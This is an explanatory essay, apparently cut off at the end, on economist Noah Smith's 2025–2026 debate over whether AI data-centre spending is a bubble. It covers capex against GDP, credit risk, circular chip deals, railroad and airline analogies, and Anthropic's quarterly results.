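# Noah Smith and the 2025 debate over whether AI is a bubble

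## What did Noah Smith mean by an AI bubble, and how large was the boom?

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued in 2025 that AI is a useful technology that people will keep using. He also argued that the boom in AI spending could end in a bust, meaning a sharp fall in investment and asset prices, often with defaults on debt.

Most of that spending goes on data centres, which are buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them when people ask questions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, known in the industry as hyperscalers, build the most. Money spent on buildings and chips counts as capital expenditure, or capex, because companies expect to use them for years.

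Smith writes a Substack newsletter for a general audience. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*, called him "a widely read economics Substacker" in Fortune. He does not expect AI to remake the economy overnight. In an interview, Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, the hosts argued that if AI were about to push growth to 20% a year, people would borrow heavily against their future wealth and interest rates would shoot up, but rates have not done so. Smith replied that markets expect significant growth but nothing so extreme, because limits on land and energy slow down what software can do in the physical world.

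Between August and December 2025 he published five posts on the boom and how it might end.

- On 3 August, in *Will data centers crash the economy?* (2025), Smith asked whether loans to the builders of data centres could set off a financial crisis.
- On 10 August, in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* (2025), he argued that competition would limit what AI companies earn.
- On 12 October, in *America's future could hinge on whether AI slightly disappoints* (2025), he warned that AI could cause a crash by falling only a little short of what its keenest backers hoped.
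- On 22 October, in a post on "circular" deals that Asia Times republished, he looked at chipmakers that invest in their own customers.
- In December, in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* (2025), he described three different ways a bust could come about.

Smith first wrote about the damage a bust might do, and more than two months later he said what kind of bubble he meant.

### Three kinds of bubble

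Smith defines speculative and extrapolative bubbles in his post of 12 October. In a speculative bubble, buyers know that an asset costs too much but buy it anyway because they think they can sell before the crash. Someone might pay $100 for a share she believes is worth $60, expecting to sell it for $120 next month. In an extrapolative bubble, people see a price rising and wrongly conclude that a real trend is behind it. A family with no intention of selling quickly might pay a high price for a house because local prices have risen by 10% a year for five years and they count on a sixth.

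Smith calls the third kind an industrial bubble, a name he borrowed from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In this kind, investors study a real technology, honestly believe it will create a great deal of value, and turn out to be wrong. For example, a company might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre, at 8% interest, or $800 million a year. It expects to make $1 billion a year after running costs by renting out the computers, but makes only $700 million. The company cannot pay its interest in full, even though nobody gambled on a rising price and the computers work as promised.

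Smith expected any AI crash to be of this industrial kind. He still called it a financial event, since banks get hurt, but he thought the cause would be a mistake about technology rather than markets "going haywire". He therefore worried less about a fall in AI stocks than about the wave of loan defaults behind it. Stocks would fall once investors lowered their expectations, but he thought the defaults would hurt far more.

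Smith said he expected this kind because nearly all the pessimists of 2025 were worried about the technology. He quoted a Bloomberg feature that collected their complaints. It reported that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers had found that 95% of organisations saw no return on their AI projects, that developers were getting smaller gains from larger models, and that power grids might not supply enough electricity. This is a fairly weak argument, because a crash can have a cause that few commentators are worried about.

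Share prices offer somewhat better evidence, though Smith gathered it to make a different point, that investors did not expect AI companies to take all the money in the economy. In his 10 August post, he noted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a price-to-earnings ratio of around 30, meaning that investors paid about $30 for each dollar of annual profit. He considered that ratio, and those of the big listed AI companies, somewhat high but not astronomical. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the three best-known private developers of AI models, were together valued at less than $1 trillion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was valued at about $4.5 trillion. If speculation or extrapolation were driving the market, share prices should have been much higher relative to profits.

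However, the same ratios are a poor way to detect an industrial bubble. Smith pointed out in the post that Asia Times carried that Nvidia by then earned almost all its revenue from data centres. The boom had raised Nvidia's profits, which made its high share price look moderate by comparison. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, those profits would shrink, and investors would have had no warning from the ratio.

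The invented data centre above also shows why Smith thought a crash was "more likely than a lot of people in the tech world" did. Its income was 30% below plan, which would be a decent start for most new products, but it defaulted because its debt payments stayed the same. AI could therefore cause a crash without failing. Smith wrote in October that it "just has to mildly disappoint the most ardent optimists."

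By December, Smith had described three mistakes investors might be making. In what he called the Virtual Reality Scenario, they overrate how useful AI is. In the Railroad Scenario, they are right about its usefulness but wrong about how soon it will make money. In the Airline Scenario, AI produces value quickly, but competition keeps AI companies from turning it into profit. Smith dismissed the first scenario, writing "This tech is for real", but only that one strictly fits his October definition of an industrial bubble as a mistake about how valuable the technology is. To cover the other two, the term has to mean a mistake about what a technology will earn for the people who paid for it. That wider meaning suits his argument as a whole, since he believed in the technology but doubted the returns.

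### How large the boom was

Smith wrote his first post in August 2025, just after the big technology companies had reported their quarterly results. He took his main figure from Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal, who reported that seven companies had spent a record $102.5 billion on capex (buildings and equipment) in their latest quarters. Apple, Nvidia and Tesla accounted for only $6.7 billion of it, which leaves about $96 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Smith added that capex had passed a third of total sales at Microsoft and Meta.

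Smith's explanation was that nobody yet knew who would profit from AI, but everybody could see it would need enormous computing power. Running a model already cost more than training it, and developers were improving their models partly by having them do more computing for each answer. A technology company could stay out of the boom, as Apple more or less did, or spend heavily and hope to find a way to profit later. The four hyperscalers chose to spend. Lichtenberg reported that August that they forecast $364 billion in capital spending for 2025.

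Those sums have since doubled. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the same four firms' guidance for the year after their October 2026 results and got $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). In the third quarter the four firms spent more than $210 billion, over twice what they had spent in the quarter that startled Smith.

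### The comparison with telecoms

Because prices rise and economies grow, writers on investment booms compare spending from different decades as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In a July 2025 post excerpted by Willison (2025), Paul Kedrosky, an investor and technology commentator, estimated that spending on AI data centres as a share of GDP was about a fifth of the peak for American railways in the nineteenth century. He also wrote that it had already passed the peak of telecom spending during the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet companies that ended in 2000.

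Smith liked Kedrosky's work and used his chart, but he noticed a problem with the telecom bar. It showed spending in 2020, when companies were building 5G mobile networks and laying fibre. The late 1990s telecom boom was the one to compare with AI, because it ended in a crash. Smith took the size of that boom from *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Mark Doms added up the capex of publicly traded telecom companies and found that it rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002.

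Smith rounded the peak to $120 billion. American GDP in 2000 was $10.25 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* table, which holds official government data. The sum is then:

$120 billion ÷ $10,250 billion = 0.0117, or about 1.2%.

Smith wrote in August 2025 that the telecom boom's peak of 1.2% of GDP was "about where the data center boom is now". Other figures are similar. The hyperscalers forecast that they would spend $364 billion in 2025, which is 1.2% of that year's GDP of $30.86 trillion. Jens Nordvig of the research firm Exante Data used Nvidia's revenue to estimate that spending on AI data centres in 2025 was $387 billion, or about 1.3% of GDP, up from 0.3% in 2023 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, also put the telecom peak at 1.2% in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026). He gave 1.4% for the hyperscalers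 in 2025, which suggests that they spent more than they had forecast in the summer.

Kedrosky's post also included a higher figure from another analyst, about 2% of GDP. That figure included a multiplier, which accounts for the further spending that follows when builders and suppliers spend what they have earned. The 1.2% figure for telecom does not include a multiplier, so the two should not be compared directly.

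By Smith's numbers, the AI boom had matched the telecom boom in size by mid-2025 but had not clearly passed it. He did not think this weakened Kedrosky's case, because data centre spending was still rising and he saw no obvious reason for it to peak in 2025.

Both men's figures need a further correction. The hyperscalers build all over the world, so dividing their total capex by American GDP overstates the American boom. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that roughly 70% of their capex is in the United States. The telecom figure needs a smaller cut. Doms noted that the Census Bureau's totals were usually about 90% of his, probably because some of the companies also invested abroad. The table applies both adjustments.

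| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share after removing spending abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom companies, 2000 | $121 billion | 1.2% | about 1.1% |
| Four hyperscalers, forecast for 2025 | $364 billion | 1.2% | about 0.8% |
| Four hyperscalers, guidance for 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3–2.4% | 1.6–1.7% |

The last row uses GDP for 2025, so its percentages are slightly too high. The hyperscaler rows are also rough, because they leave out smaller builders such as CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, and include spending that has little to do with AI. Fitzgerald attributes only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 to its cloud computing business. Even so, the adjusted figures suggest that Kedrosky was early. AI spending inside the United States was probably still somewhat below the telecom peak in the summer of 2025, and had risen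 well above it by the end of 2026.

Hyperscaler capex has also grown much faster than telecom spending, which by Slok's estimate never gained more than about 0.15 percentage points of GDP a year. Hyperscaler capex is on course to gain 0.85 points a year between 2025 and 2027, when analysts expect it to reach 3.1% of GDP. The American housing boom was larger, at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, but it also grew more slowly.

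Spending as a share of GDP measures how much money goes in each year, but not how long the purchases last. "These are not railroads," Kedrosky wrote in the post that Willison excerpted, since data centres need new hardware every few years to stay profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on the data centres themselves, which last between seven and 40 years.

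## How could a data centre bust hurt the wider economy?

In his August 2025 post, which Asia Times republished, Smith described three ways a data centre bust could do harm. Shareholders in the big technology companies would lose money. The companies would stop building, which would slow the economy directly. Enough borrowers might also default to cause a financial crisis, which he called the scariest possibility.

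### Losses for shareholders

Smith said least about shareholders. He thought that when a crash is mostly a fall in stock and bond prices, as in 2000, everyone takes losses and ends up "a bit poorer".

Those losses matter more now, because rising share prices have been holding up consumer spending. People who own shares tend to spend more when prices rise and to cut back when they fall. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used an estimate published by the Banque de France that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. On that estimate, the stock market produced about half of the growth in American consumer spending in 2025. Chinn then asked what would happen if a $3 trillion fall in share values lasted through the fourth quarter of 2026. Consumers would cut their spending by roughly:

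$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP.

Consumer spending had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so Chinn expected the economy to slow but not shrink. A full AI crash could be several times larger. If American shareholders lost $10 trillion, spending would fall by $270 billion by the same calculation, or nearly 0.9% of GDP. Chinn also warned that a disorderly fall would reduce spending further by making people uncertain about the future.

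In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman got a similar answer from a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses for its forecasts. He estimated that data centre building and the stock market boom had together raised GDP by about 0.6% by the third quarter of 2026, with building alone accounting for only 0.3%. If both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman said this was "nothing resembling a recession", though he stressed that he had used only one model.

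### A halt in investment

In 2025, economists thought the investment itself was contributing far more to growth. Smith's August post cited a claim by Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research that AI capex had added more to growth over the previous two quarters than consumer spending had. In October, Smith cited an estimate from the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that without AI-related spending, the economy would have grown at an annualised rate of 0.6% in the first half of 2025, half its actual rate. Furman's own figure at the time was 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

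Dutta's comparison is less striking than it sounds, because growth depends on how much spending changes. Smith's October post quoted The Economist as saying that real consumer spending had been flat since December, so almost any growing industry would have added more to growth than consumer spending did.

Smith wondered whether the AI boom was hiding the damage from President Trump's tariffs. If it was, a bust could bring on a recession and turn the public against Trump's whole presidency. But he also cited Furman's caveat that without the boom, some of the money, workers and electricity that went into data centres would have gone into something else. Furman guessed that other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

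Furman's later figures fit that caveat but do not prove it. Private investment outside data centres and the equipment inside them fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year. AI may have drawn resources away from these projects, or companies may have cancelled them for other reasons, such as tariffs.

Imports are a bigger problem for the 2025 estimates. To calculate GDP, government statisticians add up all spending and then subtract spending on goods from abroad, which the country did not produce. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, and $75 million of that pays for imported chips and servers. The sum is then:

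$100 million of investment − $75 million of imports = $25 million added to GDP.

If the company cancels the project, American GDP is only $25 million lower, and foreign manufacturers lose the other $75 million in sales.

Furman calculated his 0.1% figure by taking technology investment out of GDP without adding back the imports that came with it, so it exaggerated how much the economy depended on AI. In 2026 he corrected for this by assuming that companies import about 90% of their computers, 80% of their communications equipment and 10% of construction, or 75% overall. By then, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imports, leaving about 0.3% of GDP in domestic spending.

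This 0.3% is the total effect since the boom took off in mid-2024, or roughly 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. Pantheon's estimate implied that AI added about 0.6 points to annual growth in early 2025. Furman calculated that if data centre spending keeps growing by another half a percent of GDP each year, it will have raised GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028, and a later bust would do more damage.

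Other economists disagree about how much the country depends on AI. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* reports the view that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centres. Economists at the University of Hawaiʻi concluded that it would be growing more slowly but not in recession (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026). Furman's estimates support the Hawaiʻi economists, since an effect of 0.15 percentage points a year could cause a recession only if the economy had almost stopped growing already.

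Smith still thought the country depended on building data centres. In August 2026 he wrote *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* on Noahpinion, in response to a sudden political turn against them. A Gallup poll had found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. New York paused construction in July, and Texas followed in August. Smith had not worried about bans in Democratic states, because developers could build in Texas instead. But he thought that bans in most states would cut off the main source of American growth, put many people out of work and damage their retirement savings.

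Although Smith opposed limits on the resources that AI can use, he thought they would make sense in the long run. AI might one day become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy beyond what ordinary people can pay.

Furman's November estimate weakens the claim about the main engine of growth, at least for the building work. Smith's point about retirement savings is stronger, because a ban would probably bring down the share prices that have been supporting consumers. It would also hurt some workers. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) showed that construction employment had risen since late 2022, with the biggest gains in the trades that data centres need. Those workers would have trouble finding similar jobs because factory and office building is in decline.

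### Who lent the money?

Furman modelled a reversal of the rise in spending and share prices, but he did not include a wave of defaults, which Smith feared most.

Smith took his theory of crises from a 2015 study by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor. They compared bubbles using long-run historical data and found them most dangerous when asset prices and credit rise together. A stock market bubble with little borrowing behind it can burst without wrecking the economy, as the dot-com bubble did, while a housing bubble built on loans does far more harm, as in 2008.

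Smith noted that "credit" here meant bank loans in particular. Suppose a bank has lent out $90 million from depositors and $10 million from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay $12 million, the bank can no longer pay back all its depositors. Well before losses reach that point, it will stop making new loans, so businesses unconnected to the bubble cannot borrow either. Telecom companies in the 1990s borrowed mainly by selling bonds. Their investors lost money, but the banks survived and kept lending.

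Smith wanted to know who was lending to data centre builders. He was fairly relaxed about companies that spent their own cash, issued shares or sold bonds, as the hyperscalers mostly did. He was more worried about private credit funds, which raise money from investors, borrow more and lend it out in deals that outsiders cannot see. Meta was then in talks to borrow about $30 billion from such lenders.

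Banks lend to private credit funds. Private equity and private credit firms received 1% of American banks' lending to non-bank financial companies in 2013 and 14% in 2025. Life insurers also lend to the funds and are among their main investors. Smith quoted a 2025 study by Carlino and colleagues, who found that life insurers held more in risky company debt than they had held in subprime mortgage securities in late 2007. If a data centre company defaulted, the fund that lent to it would lose money and might be unable to repay a bank or an insurer.

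Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had studied the banks' part of this chain and found two reasons for comfort. Most of the loans were very short, so banks could get out quickly, and most were senior, meaning the bank is repaid before the fund's investors. Suppose a fund lends out $100 million, of which $60 million came from investors and $40 million from a bank. The bank loses nothing until the fund has lost more than $60 million. The Boston economists thought losses that large would happen only in a deep and long recession, unless unusually many borrowers defaulted at the same time. They warned that people might be underestimating that risk.

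Smith thought data centres were a good example of borrowers that could default together. A fund that lends to dentists, hauliers and restaurants will see a few of them fail in most years, but rarely all at once. Data centre companies all depend on demand for AI computing, so if demand disappoints, many of them will miss their payments at the same time.

Smith ended with four warning signs. People believed this time was different because AI would change everything. A large and growing amount of debt was going into a single industry. Private credit, a hidden corner of finance, had grown very quickly. Banks, and perhaps insurers, were tied to private credit in many ways. Smith admitted he did not know how much the financial system depended on life insurers. He wrote that the danger "doesn't scream '2008,'" but he thought it was better to start worrying early.

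Smith's argument is convincing about how a crisis could spread, but less so about how big it would be. In 2025 the largest builders still paid for most of their data centres with their own cash, and he had no figure for how much private credit had gone into AI.

### Circular deals

Many people who feared a bubble in 2025 pointed to deals in which AI companies seemed to be passing the same money around. In September, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to fill its new data centres with Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would be helping to pay for its own sales.

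In his Asia Times post on these deals, Smith asked whether they were round-tripping or vendor finance. In round-tripping, two start-ups might each buy $1 million of advertising from the other. Neither is richer, but both can report $1 million of extra revenue to investors. In vendor finance, a seller helps a customer pay for something the customer really wants. For example, General Motors lends people the money to buy its cars.

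Smith thought the Nvidia deal was vendor finance. OpenAI paid Nvidia for chips it needed to run its business, and Nvidia did not buy anything similar in return. Nvidia also had to publish detailed accounts, and its share price had not visibly jumped after the deal, so investors did not seem to have been fooled. The arrangement also made sense because Nvidia was worth about nine times as much as OpenAI and could raise money more cheaply.

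Matthew Yglesias was more suspicious in Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*. He agreed that money moves in circles throughout the economy, but thought a very small circle gave companies more room for abuse. If even a few of the deals turned out to be scams, investors might lose confidence in sound companies too.

Smith saw a different danger, that Nvidia would lose both a large customer and its investment if OpenAI failed. In effect, Nvidia was borrowing to increase its existing bet on AI. But four customers provided more than half of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, and helping OpenAI grow would make Nvidia less dependent on them. Smith concluded that the deals left the industry more exposed to an AI crash but less exposed to the failure of any one company.

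His claim about diversification was doubtful even then. OpenAI was also buying chips from AMD and had signed contracts worth $300 billion with Oracle and up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, so its failure would have hurt all of them.

Some of Smith's readers raised another objection in the comments on Noahpinion. Car makers lend to buyers, they argued, because the car market is mature and they want to sell more cars. They asked why Nvidia needed to help anyone buy AI chips if demand was growing so fast. Another reader replied that Nvidia was already selling every chip its manufacturer, TSMC, could make, so its money could not increase the number sold. But the money could help OpenAI compete for chips against richer buyers such as Meta, and so push up the price.

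That reply explains why Nvidia might finance a customer in a strong market, but it does not fully answer the objection. OpenAI needed Nvidia's money because other investors would not supply as much on terms OpenAI liked. Demand for chips may have been strong, but some of it came from a company that could not pay for them on its own.

The deals have since become riskier. In July 2026, Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio and financing OpenAI's purchase of another $350 billion of chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Together these would concentrate $600 billion of support on one customer. A guarantee is also riskier than an investment in shares, because a shareholder can lose only what it invested, while Nvidia would have to pay OpenAI's lenders if OpenAI could not. Nvidia's shares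 fell by 4.5% on the news, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default jumped.

### Lending in late 2026

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projected that capex at the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) would exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time would be more than the cash their businesses bring in. The hyperscalers are making up the difference with bonds, leases, private credit and separate companies set up to own data centres.

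The Federal Reserve examined this borrowing in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. According to a summary by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Established technology companies with good credit ratings had issued most of the debt. By Smith's reasoning, their bonds are less dangerous than bank loans.

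Seven technology companies also have about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. A company that has promised to rent a data centre for years owes the rent even if it has no use for the computers.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the businesses involved, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That includes utilities and very profitable technology companies, so only part of it would be at risk in a bust. The Fed judged the banks to be sound, with capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) near record levels. It was less confident about life insurers, which had borrowed heavily.

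Private credit is under some strain. Business development companies, a type of private credit fund, have been limiting withdrawals, and more money has been leaving them than coming in. Even so, a Bloomberg Intelligence survey found that demand was holding firm while investors grew more cautious (Randall, 2026, *Private credit demand holds firm, but investors are growing cautious*).

Lenders are most nervous about CoreWeave. In October its bonds fell to distressed levels, prices so low that investors see a serious risk of default, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The bonds fell again the following week, but analysts quoted in Burns's *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (2026) said that companies like CoreWeave had other ways to raise money.

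The Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Krugman (2026) predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that lenders would end the boom. He thought companies would have to postpone or cancel many of their planned data centres, because lenders were either refusing to lend or demanding much higher interest. He pointed to the soaring cost of insuring AI companies' debt, especially CoreWeave's, and to signs of strain at Oracle. He also expected public opposition to slow construction, as more local governments refused permits.

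Krugman would welcome a slowdown in data centre construction because he thinks companies would waste less money, and the bubble might deflate slowly instead of bursting and damaging the whole economy. Two months earlier, Smith had warned that stopping construction would itself cause that wider damage.

Furman's estimates suggest that Krugman is right about the building work, since most of the lost spending would have gone abroad. His argument is weaker on share prices, which depend on what investors expect AI to earn. Investors who see lenders pulling back may sell quickly. By late October the biggest builders showed little sign of cutting back, and still planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

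## Could AI succeed and its investors still lose money?

AI could work as well as its investors hope and still earn them too little. Two of the scenarios Smith described in December 2025 end this way: the Railroad Scenario, in which profits come too late, and the Airline Scenario, in which competition takes them away.

### The Railroad Scenario

The first name comes from the American railway boom, which ended in 1873 when a wave of railway loans went bad and caused a banking crisis. Smith pointed out that the country's total length of track kept growing after the crash, with only a brief slowdown. He concluded that America had financed its railways "faster than they could capture value", not that it had built too many.

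A railway can borrow money quickly but needs years to earn it back. It has to lay track and then find customers with goods to ship, many of whom appear only after the railway has made new towns and industries possible. Smith's example was the Sears catalogue, which let people across the country order goods for delivery by rail. It did not begin to change American shopping until 1888, 15 years after the crash.

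AI companies could face the same delay if businesses need a decade to work out how to use the technology. To show when this becomes dangerous, Smith imagined a company that makes $50 billion in profit every year. If it spends $40 billion a year on data centres and all of them turn out to be worthless, it has a bad year and moves on. If it spends $70 billion, it has to borrow:

$70 billion spent − $50 billion earned = $20 billion of new debt each year.

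After five years the company owes $100 billion, or about $110 billion if it pays 5% interest and borrows to cover the interest too. If the data centres then earn nothing, it needs more than two years of profit to repay its lenders.

The company survives because its $50 billion comes from a business that an AI bust would not destroy. Google's money, similarly, comes largely from search advertising. CoreWeave and the developers of AI models had no such business. Smith thought many of them could go bankrupt if AI took ten years or more to pay off. He also warned that the hyperscalers might soon spend more than they earned, and as a group they have since done so.

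### What happened in 1873

Richard White, who has written a history of the railways across the American West, gives a less flattering account of them. In an interview for *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), he said that experienced railway managers in the East had calculated early on that these lines had too little traffic to pay for themselves. The promoters knew little about running railways but a lot about getting subsidies and loans. They took out profits and left shareholders and bondholders with the costs.

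Investors were wary, so a railway might get only $75 or $80 for a bond on which it had to repay $100. At $75, a company that needed $100 million for construction had to promise to repay:

$100 million ÷ 0.75 = $133 million, plus interest.

The promoters hoped to cover such debts by selling land the government had given them. But settlers could produce little in places like Nevada and Utah, and farmers farther east were already growing more than they could sell.

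White's account weakens Smith's claim that the railways' only problem was timing. The growth in track after 1873 shows that somebody was willing to pay for more railways, but not that the earlier lines had been worth their cost. White also described further railway busts in the 1880s and 1890s. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt after the 1873 crash, finished its line to the Pacific coast in 1883, and went bankrupt again in 1893.

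The Northern Pacific also helped to start the panic. Jay Cooke, a banker who had sold government bonds during the Civil War, agreed to sell the railway's bonds to the public. When investors bought too few of them, his bank lent the railway its own money to keep construction going. The bank closed on 18 September 1873, and other banks and brokers soon failed. Tiarsmith (2026) writes in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that more than a hundred railways went bankrupt and that the depression that followed lasted five years, whereas Smith had said it lasted a decade.

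Cooke's failure complicates Smith's view that bonds are safer than bank loans, because bonds protect a bank only if other people buy them. A bank today could get into the same trouble if it lent to a data centre builder, expecting bond investors to take over the debt, and those investors no longer wanted it.

One reassuring difference, as Thompson noted, is that rich technology companies had paid for most of the AI boom out of their own cash, while the government backed the western railways from the start. But he also saw that borrowing had begun to rise sharply by autumn 2025.

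The AI boom may also lose the advantage of being smaller than the railway boom. Smith wrote in October 2025 that the railway boom dwarfed spending on data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh now projects that AI spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make the AI boom the larger of the two relative to the economy.

### What a bust would leave behind

Smith thought the telecom bust of 2000 to 2002 followed the same pattern as the railways. Telecom companies were right that people would want far more internet traffic, but they laid cables long before that demand arrived. *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026) reports that more than 95% of their fibre-optic cable was unused in the early 2000s. Unlike Smith's railways, the telecom companies had built too much for their time. But fibre lasts for decades, so other companies could use it after the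 original investors had lost their money.

An AI bust would leave less behind because computer hardware has a short life, a point Kedrosky stressed in the post Willison excerpted. Chips wear out, and they go out of date as newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a large site for training AI models, drawing 200 megawatts of power, costs about $8.2 billion, with about $5.5 billion going to computing equipment and $2.7 billion to the property and its power supply. If a bust left the site idle for six years, a typical useful life for servers, the building and its power connection would still be valuable, but most of the equipment would not. The hope that a bust leaves useful assets behind therefore applies to only about a third of the spending.

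Short-lived chips also make the Railroad Scenario more dangerous. A railway that survived the Panic of 1873 could later carry parcels for the Sears catalogue on much of the same route. The owner of this data centre has about six years to earn back $5.5 billion, or more than $900 million a year before interest and electricity. But a surplus of chips would not last long, whereas unused fibre stayed in the ground and competed with new fibre.

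So far, old chips have held their value better than Kedrosky's argument suggests. Nvidia introduced its H100 chip in 2022, yet the price of renting one rose by more than 50% between December 2025 and November 2026, according to Furman's figures, cited by Thompson. AI companies wanted more computing than they could get, so even an ageing chip earned more. However, a bust would end that shortage, and rents would fall just as lenders were trying to recover their money by selling the chips.

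### The Airline Scenario

The second danger Smith saw, regardless of timing, was that AI might turn out like solar power or airlines, which are very useful but have low profit margins.

Suppose an AI model saves a law firm $100 each time it checks a contract, and the computing costs $10. If only one company sells such a model, it can charge $90 and keep $80. If five companies sell equally good models, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is only a little above $10. The law firm then keeps almost all the benefit. The AI companies can pay for the computing for each contract, but they cannot recover the billions they spent on developing the models.

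This argument built on a point Smith had made in August 2025, that AI companies' share prices were moderate. He thought investors remembered that companies compete and that the return on capital falls as businesses build more of it.

Those share prices are weak evidence that competition was the reason, because investors would also have paid moderate prices if they doubted that AI would transform the economy.

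The economist Brad DeLong thought the Airline Scenario was the most likely of the three. When he republished the free part of Smith's December post, he added a reason he thought Smith had missed. Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft all have very profitable businesses that a popular AI service could threaten. People might ask a chatbot instead of searching on Google, for example, or care less about having an iPhone if an assistant worked just as well on a cheap phone.

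DeLong predicted that if OpenAI or anyone else came close to that kind of power, the giants would give away AI that was good enough. Microsoft had done this to Netscape, which sold an early web browser, by including its own browser with Windows at no extra charge. Google could lose money on a free chatbot for years and still come out ahead if doing so protected its search advertising.

This argument is good for public chatbots but weaker for AI that does long tasks. Microsoft could give away another copy of its browser at almost no cost, while an AI company has to pay for computing every time someone uses its model. A program that works for hours on a company's software would be expensive to give away. Businesses may also pay for a better model when mistakes are costly, even if a free one is good enough for most questions.

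### Smith's change of mind

In April 2026, Smith wrote in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that a bubble was "looking a lot less likely". AI had found its "killer app" in coding agents, which can write a program or analyse data with little supervision. Businesses were paying a lot for them, and Anthropic, which had concentrated on business customers, was earning money faster than Smith thought OpenAI could.

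He also had second thoughts about competition. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the market, while Meta and xAI were struggling to keep up. Smith thought cybersecurity could strengthen the leaders. If criminals attack a bank with the best available model, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, so neither side can settle for a cheaper one. He expected similar contests in lawsuits, financial trading and fraud prevention.

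In August 2025 Smith had cited competition as a reason not to fear that a few "Robot Lords" would own everything. Eight months later he worried that a small number of people could end up controlling most of the economy's purchasing power. He still thought low profits were possible, because Google and Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed.

Smith's April argument about cybersecurity explains why customers would want the best model, but not why its maker would earn high profits. If two companies sell models that are about equally good, a bank can use one company's offer to negotiate a lower price from the other. High profits require one company to stay clearly ahead, or both to avoid a price war.

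In November 2026, Smith discussed a possible AI bust with the technology writer Azeem Azhar and wrote that they had not reached "any firm conclusions" (Smith and Azhar 2026, *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom*).

### Revenue and profit at Anthropic

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had taken in $17 billion in three months, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

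| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The revenue is strong evidence that customers find AI useful. It also counts against the Railroad Scenario, because sales grew twelvefold in a year, while the railroad example involved a 15-year wait for the Sears catalogue. But revenue doesn't show how much money will be left after the company pays its bills.

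Anthropic's losses include large costs that it did not pay in cash. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes had become more valuable, so the company had to record a larger liability. The operating loss of $567 million leaves out that charge, but it includes $2 billion of other non-cash costs for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity.

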